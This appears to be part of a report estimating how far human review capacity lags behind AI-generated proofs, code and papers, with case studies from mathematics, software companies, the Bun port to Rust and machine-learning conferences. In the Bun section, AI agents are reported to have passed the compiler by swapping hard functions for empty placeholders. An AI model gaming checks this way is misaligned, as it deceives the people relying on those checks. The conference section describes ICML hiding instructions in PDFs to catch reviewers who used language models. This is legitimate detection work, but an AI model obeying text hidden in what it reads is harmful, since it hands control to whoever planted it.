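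The committee released the 1,147 pages later in November. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says the committee's work on the pure Yang–Mills material consists mainly of checking that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. He also says its assessments of OpenAI's more ambitious claims, about theories that include matter, are "highly incomplete". Woit is a severe critic of the whole exercise, but the committee's own statement about the written proof also shows how far understanding is behind verification.

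### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that would limit how far the distribution of primes can stray from a standard formula. He also claimed to have proved the generalised version, on which many other theorems depend. He published 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that checking the statement and looking for hidden assumptions could take weeks.

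Checking a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. They used several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that dozens of people recompiled the code, and that the checks also cover the generalised hypothesis for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider families.

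The checking was fast partly because Mathlib already defined the Riemann hypothesis, so two comparison programs could confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. In the Yang–Mills case, where specialists disagree about what counts as existence, five physicists had to make the comparison themselves. If mathematicians agreed on formal statements of other open problems in advance, they would do this part of the checking once instead of repeating it for every claimed solution.

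Understanding has not kept pace. Alpöge says he isn't yet an expert in the parts of the argument Claude worked out, and that his own description of them "might make zero sense". Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a draft explanation. But in December IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had published a complete readable account and that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, a Fields medallist, said nobody yet fully understands the proof.

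Reading the machine-generated proof in full would not be practical. Alpöge said that his attempt to generate a written version had passed 250,000 pages, which would take one person 100 years to read at ten pages a day and 250 working days a year. That page count is a poor basis for planning, since he never published the draft and later apologised for a joke about the figure. Reading the 17 million lines of code would take 68 years at 1,000 lines per working day. People will understand the proof only if someone finds a much shorter explanation, and nobody knows how short that can be.

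### Refereeing the 722 manuscripts

Suppose journals had to referee OpenAI's October release with the usual two referees for each manuscript. Forty hours per referee might be enough for a fairly direct argument and 200 for a difficult one, though both figures are assumptions. The table converts the hours into person-years of 1,600 hours spent only on refereeing.

| Policy | Hours | Person-years |
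|---|---|---|
| Two referees, 40 hours each | 57,760 | 36 |
| Two referees, 200 hours each | 288,800 | 180 |
| First Proof's rate (about 12 hours per manuscript in all) | 8,900 | 6 |
| Lean replaces refereeing for the 300 formalised results | 38,300 to 172,400 | 24 to 108 |
| Lean replaces refereeing for all 719 remaining results | 11,500 | 7 |

In the last two rows, two specialists spend an assumed eight hours each comparing every formal statement with the claim. First Proof's rate is probably too low, because its referees read short solutions to problems that people had already solved.

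More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI in mathematics. If each gave 160 hours a year, as experts in the worked case do, the total would be 480,000 hours, more than the highest estimate in the table. If each gave 15 hours, the total would be 45,000, less than either estimate for two referees. The world has many more research mathematicians than that. Assuming there are 50,000, the highest estimate comes to less than six hours each, so the profession as a whole is large enough to referee this release.

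Monthly releases like this one would be harder to absorb, because refereeing them would take about 430 to 2,200 person-years a year. Cost would do little to prevent releases at that rate, since Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing.

### Specialists, willingness or readability

The total does not show how few people can referee any one result. First Proof recruited 30 specialists to cover ten problems, so at the same rate the 372 groups would need 1,116. The burden would also be uneven. If five of the manuscripts were on a topic in which ten people could find a subtle error, and each manuscript needed two referees for 200 hours, all ten people would spend 200 hours refereeing. An expert in the worked case takes on only 160 hours of reviewing in a year. The Yau alliance in China, which aims to build a network of more than 1,000 scientists,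 would ease this shortage only if its members learned the right topics.

Mathematicians who could check the proofs may not want to. Sundararajan objects to companies releasing a "deluge of unverified proofs" and leaving researchers to check them unpaid. The group advising OpenAI asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's recommendations on publication but refused this request, saying it needs to keep evaluating its internal models. It has since offered support for workshops and conferences where researchers can examine the results. The quick response to the Riemann proof shows that mathematicians will volunteer for a famous problem, at least when the computer does most of the work. Few of the 722 manuscripts are likely to attract the same enthusiasm.

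Unreadable writing makes both problems worse because it adds to the hours every referee needs. David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, says in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) that a human mathematician can't understand most of the 722. In First Proof's third batch, reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and even the top system received negative average marks for exposition on a third of its answers.

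Competition between companies can leave too little time for rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked with Alpöge on related fluid equations, apologised in September for papers they had written largely with AI. Mint reports that he called one of them "AI slop" and said outside pressure had kept them from spending the weeks needed to make the proofs readable. Skipping that work leaves it to the readers. If 80 hours of rewriting saved ten readers 20 hours each, it would save 120 hours overall.

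For the largest proofs, readability seems to be the tightest limit on human checking. Mathematicians were using the 18-page unit-distance proof within a week, while five eminent physicists don't claim to understand the 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills. The comparison is imperfect because Yang–Mills is also a much harder subject. For the hundreds of smaller results, the limit is more likely to be how many hours the right specialists are willing to give.

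### Whether machine checking is enough

Alpöge thinks the Lean code should settle any doubt about his proof. The one-day certification supports him on whether the theorem is true. Tom Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture was too difficult for its referees to check fully, wrote in October that automatic formalisation "has become a practical reality in 2026". Others also want to automate the refereeing of ordinary written proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes one such system and tests it against the reports of First Proof's human referees. One step checks whether a proof addresses the assigned problem at all.

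Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told a Royal Society meeting on 29 October that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. He is a leading expert on Lean, so his objection is hard to dismiss as hostility to computer proof. The companies could address some of it by checking that each paper matches its code before they publish.

A working group of mathematicians released the Leiden Declaration in June with the backing of the International Mathematical Union. It asks that people remain responsible for mathematical results and be open about their use of AI. OpenAI accepts part of this. When it published ten results in August, it said it took responsibility for their correctness, but that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how its system had produced the arguments. Sign-off by a company leaves open whether any named person there understood each proof well enough to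 vouch for it.

Terence Tao is concerned about what happens after a result is known to be true. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he said that optimising for problem-solving alone is "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compares open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the landscape around them, and thinks failed attempts can teach more than the final solution. In their open letter of September, the Fields medallists say that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or isolate the new ideas. They also say that AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" without willing mathematicians to develop them.

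Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, fears that within a decade or two the literature could expand enormously while no human community truly understands it. Preventing that would take far more work than confirming that the theorems are true. If every result in the October release had a Lean proof, comparing the statements would take about 7 person-years under the table's assumptions. Writing an account of each of the 372 groups that others could learn from would take another 186 person-years, assuming one mathematician spent six months on each.

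## Field evidence from software engineering

Software companies keep better records of checking than journals do. A developer usually proposes a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before somebody merges it into the product. The system logs who wrote the change, who approved it and how long each step took. Automated tests do part of the checking, as Lean does in mathematics, but they prove less, because a passing test shows only that the program behaved correctly in the cases the test's author thought to include.

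### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average.

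In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. Developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

How much of the increase AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it. The main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by the end, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 to 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was also much larger in newer code (44 per cent) than in code begun before 2022 (12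 per cent, and possibly nothing), which fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on mature projects. Reviewers had to deal with every extra pull request, whether or not AI had caused it.

### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The number of people writing code must also have grown about 1.5-fold, since 3.1 divided by 2.09 is 1.48. The two groups presumably grew at the same rate because they were mostly the same people.

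This makes hiring a poor remedy. If every pull request needs one reviewer, a developer who opens 44 a month creates 44 reviews for colleagues. The average developer was active 15 days a month, so that is nearly three reviews per active day. A new developer who writes and reviews as much as everyone else doesn't change the load per reviewer, so hiring helps only if the new people review more than they write.

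The company kept up mainly by having people review less of the code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that people commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The table converts these shares into numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming the shares and the growth in volume cover the same period.

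| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, and reviewers already approved half of all pull requests this way before AI wrote much of the code. The logs don't record how long reviewers spent reading. Still, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. AI-written code didn't give reviewers less to comment on, since pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author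 in the same month.

If the company had kept its old standard of human comments on 39 per cent of pull requests, the 65 commented reviews in the table would have supported about 167 pull requests instead of 310. Output per developer would then have risen by about 13 per cent instead of 109 per cent. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because reviewers could have commented on more pull requests if they had written less code themselves. But it suggests that much of the doubling in output depended on accepting less human review.

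Overall waiting times could give the false impression that reviewers had caught up. Up to early 2025, one in ten of the pull requests that received a human comment took longer than about 63 hours from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merge. This figure rose to a peak of 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them were bypassing substantive review.

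### What a flat revert rate shows

A revert undoes a change that has gone into the product, usually because it caused trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because a company merging badly broken code would have had to undo a lot of it.

The revert rate is much weaker evidence that the unreviewed code was sound. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code. Some faults do no visible harm for years, and code that works today may still be hard for the next developer to change. A stable rate also means more reverts in total when output grows. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

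Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than any other kind of work. Developers may have been using AI to fix old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced, but He and colleagues had no issue-tracker data to show which. They found that authors followed an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same project within two weeks more often than they did after other changes. But authors also followed up with new features more often, by almost the same amount. This comparison counts only fixes by the original author, so it misses repairs by colleagues.

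He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat too, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Because volume also grew, the number of unmerged pull requests rose about fivefold, from 9 to 47 on a scale where the total opened in early 2025 is 100. Some of the 47 may still have been open when the data ended. Any that a reviewer read and rejected took review time without adding to the company's count of output.

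A random audit would measure quality more directly. The company's developers opened an average of about 7,000 pull requests a month. If 32 per cent went unreviewed, that would be about 2,240 a month. Checking a random 299 of them, at an assumed half an hour each, would take about 150 hours, or slightly more than one full-time person. If 1 per cent of the unreviewed pull requests were faulty and the auditor recognised every fault, the audit would have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

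### From writing code to releasing it

More merged code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code, through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete a task alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that fewer of the comparison group would be using AI privately.

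| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

The headline comparison of 180 per cent more commits with 30 per cent more releases somewhat overstates the gap, because the commits figure includes autonomous agents and the releases figure doesn't. Demirer and colleagues estimated no effect on releases for these agents because they can't publish a release themselves. Without autonomous agents, commits rise by 145 per cent, pull requests by about 77 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

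Review by colleagues can explain only part of this pattern. The steepest fall is between lines of code and pull requests, before a developer has asked anyone else to look. Some of that fall occurs because agents write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines. Review may contribute to the later fall, from 77 per cent to 30, but so may testing, packaging and deciding what is ready for users. Release schedules also matter, because a team that publishes once a month would show no increase in releases even if each one contained twice as much.

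Demirer and colleagues infer a human bottleneck from the way the gains shrink, without measuring review separately. But overloaded reviewers don't necessarily stop code from being merged. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests per engineer rose 2.31-fold because the company let AI tools take over much of the checking.

Demirer and colleagues used the shrinking gains to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution in the CES function. They put it at 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort that goes into the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. They fitted this value to the autocomplete results, assuming that human effort at the later stages stays fixed. In the fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Autocomplete actually raised them by 10 per cent, so the fit is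 rough. Interactive agents raised them by 20 per cent, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The ceiling can therefore rise as tools take on more of the process. The estimate covers every kind of human effort, so it can't be used to calculate the shortage of expert reviewers.

Some of that effort may not need experts. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that AI does badly. He suggests that companies put more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software, by retraining existing staff or hiring.

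The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have no time to find them. Better testing might help if the apps are poor, but adding reviewers would make no difference if the problem is users' lack of time.

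### Porting Bun with an existing test suite

One project shows how much AI-written code a single engineer can check when good tests already exist. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner as the only engineer. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and supplied the model, so he had reasons to present the project favourably.

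The finished change added more than a million lines. To read it all before merging it, Sumner would have had to read about one line a second, day and night. He relied mostly on Bun's test suite, which worked equally well on the old and new programs because it was written in a different language from either. On Linux, the suite ran about 60,000 tests containing 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only after the whole suite had passed on every platform, and he also confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped.

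Besides the tests, two AI reviewers examined each piece of translated code. They saw only the change and started by assuming it was wrong. Sumner read their output to see whether they were catching real discrepancies, and compared a lot of the old and new code himself. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point, agents told to make the program compile were replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, which the compiler would have accepted. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

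At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, far more than the three to eight that developers usually manage. Sumner didn't have to attend to each one because the compiler, the tests and the reviewing agents dealt with most individual mistakes, so he could look for mistakes that many agents were making in the same way.

Nineteen known faults still got through, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, which is easy to miss when comparing two versions side by side. There may be others that nobody has reported. Sumner didn't consider passing the tests enough for a general release, so he made the new version available for trial first. It has had heavy use since June inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Willison (2026) found the new version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code.

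The port needed so little human checking partly because people had already done much of the work when they wrote the tests. Almost any question about how the new program should behave could also be answered by checking the old one. A scientist translating an old climate model into a modern language would have a similar advantage, but a scientist testing a new hypothesis has no earlier answers to compare with.

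Where tests are possible, writing them can be a good use of scarce experts' time. If a team spent 1,000 hours on tests that saved 10 hours of review on each later change, it would recover the time after 100 changes. At the rate in the table of human review, a company whose output had tripled would recover it in a third of the time.

### Sorting the faults that machines find

AI can also search for faults, including security flaws, but someone then has to decide which reports are real. After the merge, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and dealt with the findings. Sumner doesn't say how many findings there were or how many were false alarms, so it's unclear how much human work the sorting took.

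His figures for fuzzing are more useful. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and records the ones that make it fail. Bun's fuzzer ran 100 billion tests on the parts of Bun that read code and data files, which led to about 15 pull requests. For each bug found, an AI agent reproduced the failure and proposed a fix, and a person reviewed the result. Even if each review took four hours, 15 reviews would take only 60 hours.

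The work stays small because there is little to argue about when anyone can reproduce a failure. A written report of a flaw with no demonstration takes much more work to assess. Suppose a project receives 1,000 such reports, an expert needs two hours to judge each one, and 5 per cent describe real flaws. Experts would spend 2,000 hours confirming 50 flaws, or 40 hours for each, before anyone had started on a fix. If the project required a working demonstration with each report, a computer could run the demonstrations first. Suppose this removed 900 of the 950 false reports and none of the real ones. Experts would then need 200 hours to judge the remaining 100 reports, or 4 hours for each confirmed flaw.

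## Field evidence from journals and experimental laboratories

Journals and conferences rely on researchers to check one another's papers, usually in time taken from their own work. This reviewing is easiest to measure at the large machine-learning conferences, because they publish counts of submissions and reviewers. A paper there can carry as much prestige as a journal article. Researchers who submit to these conferences also took up AI early, so the strain on reviewers probably appears there sooner than in most of science.

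### Submissions and reviewers

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Over the same three years, submissions to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730. The table below covers one yearly cycle for each of the three largest machine-learning conferences, using figures from that study (for ICML's main track), ICLR (2026) and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The NeurIPS row assumes three reviews per paper, the minimum given in The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

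| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Reviews | Reviews per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 64,700 or more | 3.2 or more |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 76,139 | 4.2 |
| ICML 2026 | 23,918 | 17,310 | 90,822 | 5.2 |

The three conferences needed about 232,000 reviews. If each review takes 20 hours and each expert spends 160 hours a year reviewing, as in the worked case, that requires about 29,000 experts. The conferences' reviewer lists total almost 56,000 names, which would be more than enough if nobody reviewed for more than one conference. If the same 20,500 people staffed all three, the field would be more than 8,000 experts short. The published counts don't show how far the lists overlap or how long a review takes.

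ICML requires qualified authors to review, and 72 per cent of the reviewers who answered its survey had submitted a paper themselves. New authors therefore add reviewers as well as papers, but extra papers from existing authors add no reviewers. If AI let every author submit a third more papers, the average ICML reviewer would have to write seven reviews instead of five.

Having enough reviewers doesn't guarantee enough experts. NeurIPS says that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that inexperienced people will handle a paper, and that new topics attract submissions before the field has many specialists in them. Just over a third of respondents to ICML's survey didn't yet have a doctorate, but that doesn't mean they were all unqualified, since some may know their narrow topic better than any professor.

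NeurIPS also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews. Such an increase is nominal approval, and the authors cannot tell it from a real change of mind.

### Reviews written with AI

Many reviewers now get help from AI, whether or not the rules allow it. 24 Chasa's *Скандал в света на ИИ* reports that Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, examined 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 21 per cent, or about 16,000, as entirely AI-generated. ICLR ran two detectors of its own and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged. ICLR left the judgement to the chairs because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer may use AI only to polish a sound opinion.

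ICML banned some reviewers from using AI and, to catch violations, hid instructions in the PDFs they received telling any language model to include two specific phrases in its output. This flagged about 1.5 per cent of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and ICML rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had broken the rule. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. The two figures measure different things, since the hidden instructions would have missed someone who pasted in only their own draft for polishing. Still, the gap suggests that a conference can't tell how many of its reviewers use AI from the number it catches.

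The ban was one of two policies in a randomised trial. The other let reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Among 940 papers that had reviewers under both policies, the average difference in scores was 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, suggests that reviewers may have ignored the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pangram classed 48 per cent of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, against 35 per cent under the looser policy.

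The trial's tiny difference in average scores could hide a larger effect of AI on individual reviews. If the ban changed how people wrote only 13 in every 100 reviews, and AI shifted each of those scores by half a point, the average would move by 0.065, which is within the trial's margin of error. The survey suggests a much larger difference in AI use between the groups, which would leave less room for a hidden effect. Neither the trial nor the survey measured how many errors reviewers found.

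About three quarters of the reviewers who used AI said it saved them time, and one in eight said it made them slower. These self-reports may be inaccurate, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed. But the reasons reviewers gave for breaking the rules are useful evidence about capacity. Many of those who acknowledged doubtful use blamed heavy workloads and lack of time, and said they had relied on AI more than they intended.

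### Errors that nobody was looking for

GPTZero, another company that sells AI detection, checked 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. The Decoder reports that GPTZero confirmed at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. One paper cited a work by "John Doe and Jane Smith". A reviewer can catch such a citation with a search, without knowing the subject, yet at least three people had reviewed each paper. They may have focused on judging the ideas. An invented citation doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong, and GPTZero didn't test the results.

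ICLR used a program to extract the references from every submission and look them up in several databases and on the web. The program raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign paper into English, so ICLR rejected a flagged submission only after at least three people had examined it. This division of labour is sensible because such errors are tedious to find but easy to confirm.

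Scientific claims are harder to confirm. Scott's *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review* describes a Hugging Face hackathon in which people used AI agents to try to reproduce 2,226 ICML papers. They found at least one false or contested claim in 23 per cent of the papers. One of these was a highlighted paper with a faulty proof, and one of its reviewers had admitted not checking all the proofs carefully. ICML doesn't require reviewers to read appendices, where authors often put proofs.

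Separate teams reached opposite verdicts on the same claims for 242 papers. Scott's account is second-hand, so the figures need caution, but they illustrate how agents can find disputes with little effort and leave people the more time-consuming work of settling them. If an expert spent 20 hours on each dispute, the work would take 4,840 hours, or a year's reviewing for 30 experts in the worked case.

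### Limits on submissions

Conferences have begun to restrict what they accept for review. According to Voss, ICML's 2026 rules require authors who split one result across several papers to cite and discuss their related submissions as if these were earlier work, and ICML can reject all of the papers if they don't. For its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS barred anyone from being listed as an organiser on more than two proposals. NeurIPS (2026) reports inviting 1,021 people to review those proposals and recruiting 353.

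Other rules put pressure on reviewers. In 2025 NeurIPS let its chairs withhold reviews from authors who were late with their own, and it reversed decisions on 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* extends penalties to area chairs, who can lose their own submissions or be banned for very poor work. Penalties can make people deliver reviews without giving them more time to write them, and ICML's survey suggests that an overloaded reviewer may turn to AI to meet the deadline.

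A limit at one conference may also move papers to another. At ICML in 2026, 18,109 submissions were rejected or withdrawn. If half of these went to another conference with the same number of reviews per paper, reviewers there would have to write about 34,000 more reviews, many of them repeating work already done. Sending the old reviews along with the paper could save some of that effort, though a careless first review would then also harm the paper at the second conference.

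### How much of the growth comes from AI

AI may not account for the whole rise in submissions. The best estimate of its effect on an individual's output comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues' *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. To learn what AI prose looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its choice of words with the originals. They counted a researcher as an adopter from the first abstract that showed signs of AI help, then compared adopters' output with that of similar researchers whose abstracts showed none.

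After adopting AI, researchers posted 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly mathematics, physics and computer science. The increase was 53 per cent on bioRxiv, for biology, and 60 per cent on SSRN, for social science, law and the humanities. The increase was larger for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (43 to 89 per cent) than for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (24 to 46 per cent). That pattern fits the idea that AI mostly saved people work in writing English.

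Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't shown cause and effect. One difficulty is that an author could be counted as an adopter only by posting a paper, so adoption will tend to coincide with a productive spell. The data also end before agents could run much of a project, and current systems may have a larger effect.

Even taken at face value, these gains are too small to explain the rise in ICML submissions. If every author had adopted AI and produced 60 per cent more papers, submissions would have risen 1.6-fold, but they rose 3.8-fold in three years. Unless newer tools have a far larger effect, most of the increase must have another source, such as more people entering the field. The comparison is rough because the study leaves out the core AI subjects.

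The wider record also shows growth that began before language models. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 for changes in trend after 2022. Growth in the number of papers sped up in computer science and physics, and they associate this increase with AI. Mathematics grew little outside Asia. Health and life sciences jumped sharply in 2023 after a slump in 2022, but they think recovery from Covid is the more likely cause.

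The two studies are compatible. If a quarter of authors adopted AI and each wrote 40 per cent more, total output would rise by 10 per cent. In a field already growing by 10 per cent a year, that would look like one extra year of growth. The older trend matters as much as the new one for planning review capacity, because reviewers have to read the extra papers whatever caused the increase.

Each paper may also take longer to check. In computer science, the average reference list grew from 682 words in 2015 to 1,261 in 2025. Polished prose has also stopped being a useful sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with its help. They found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Editors who used to set aside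 badly written papers after a quick look now have to read further.

Research funders face the same problem with grant applications. Google DeepMind notes that the UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Interviews are harder to delegate to a language model, but each one takes up several experts' time at once.

### Careers and topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a much longer record of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, going back to 1980. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. The methods include older techniques such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes, so the results are mainly about scientists who analyse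 data with machine learning, and only slightly about those who write with a chatbot.

Those scientists published about three times as many papers as their colleagues and received nearly five times as many citations. They could expect to lead their first project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for others. The gaps in papers and citations persisted when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but differences in ambition or funding could still explain part of them.

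Team size may matter more than citations for the supply of experts. Papers that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists (people who had not yet led a project), compared with 2.89 on other papers. The number of established scientists differed much less, averaging 3.58 on AI papers and 4.01 on others. If AI takes over tasks that used to go to juniors, each project trains fewer people who could later check that work. But a scientist who runs three small projects instead of one may train more juniors in total, and some AI papers may come from subjects where teams were always small.

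The claim that AI narrows science rests on a comparison of topics. Hao and colleagues used software to place each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers and measured how much of the space each batch covered. The AI batches covered 4.63 per cent less, most likely because AI papers cluster where data are abundant. This shows that AI papers are more alike than others, but not that science as a whole has narrowed, because the other 99 per cent of papers are still there. Science would narrow if many scientists left neglected topics to join the cluster.

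Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign of that so far. Topics in physics and mathematics stayed about as varied as before. Computer science has been narrowing since at least 2015, but slightly more slowly in recent years. Biomedical papers seemed to converge after 2022, but most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' roles. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reports that research using AI scores higher for both novelty and citations, and that the results depend on whether scientists adapt AI to their subject or merely import it. The three studies define variety and novelty differently, so their findings don't flatly contradict one another.

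A narrower literature would ease the staffing problem in one respect, because a few large specialties need fewer reviewers than many small ones with the same total load. But fewer people could check a result from a neglected topic.

### Testing Co-Scientist's drugs

In experimental science, a paper usually comes after a long series of physical tests, and the shortage may lie in those tests. Peltz's search for liver-fibrosis drugs is a small example. Two of the three drugs Co-Scientist chose worked in liver cells, and neither of the two Peltz chose did.

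Chance could easily produce that result. If exactly two of the five drugs work, a random split into groups of three and two puts both working drugs in the group of three 30 per cent of the time. A trial with nine drugs from the agent and six from the expert could have been fairly convincing, because with the same success rates that probability would fall below 2 per cent. It would still have compared the agent with one scientist on one disease, and a drug that works in cells often fails in patients.

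The test does show how the choice of experiments affects the demand for laboratories. A laboratory that can test 100 drugs a year would find five useful ones if 5 per cent of the candidates work. If better choices raised the share to 20 per cent, it would find 20 with the same staff and equipment. An agent that supplied ten times as many candidates of the old quality would add nothing, because the laboratory couldn't test the extra ones. Choosing experiments well, whether a person or an agent does it, can therefore partly make up for a lack of instruments.

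Google DeepMind says that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need, and expects agents to make this worse. It has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and pays for independent scientists to test ideas from Co-Scientist. The company benefits if people blame slow progress on limited laboratory capacity rather than on the quality of its agents' ideas. Only testing many of those ideas can show which explanation is right.

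### The A-Lab dispute

Automation could supply more tests, and the best-known attempt in materials science automated the interpretation of results too. In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it tried to make. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the set of peaks that a crystal produces when it scatters X-rays.

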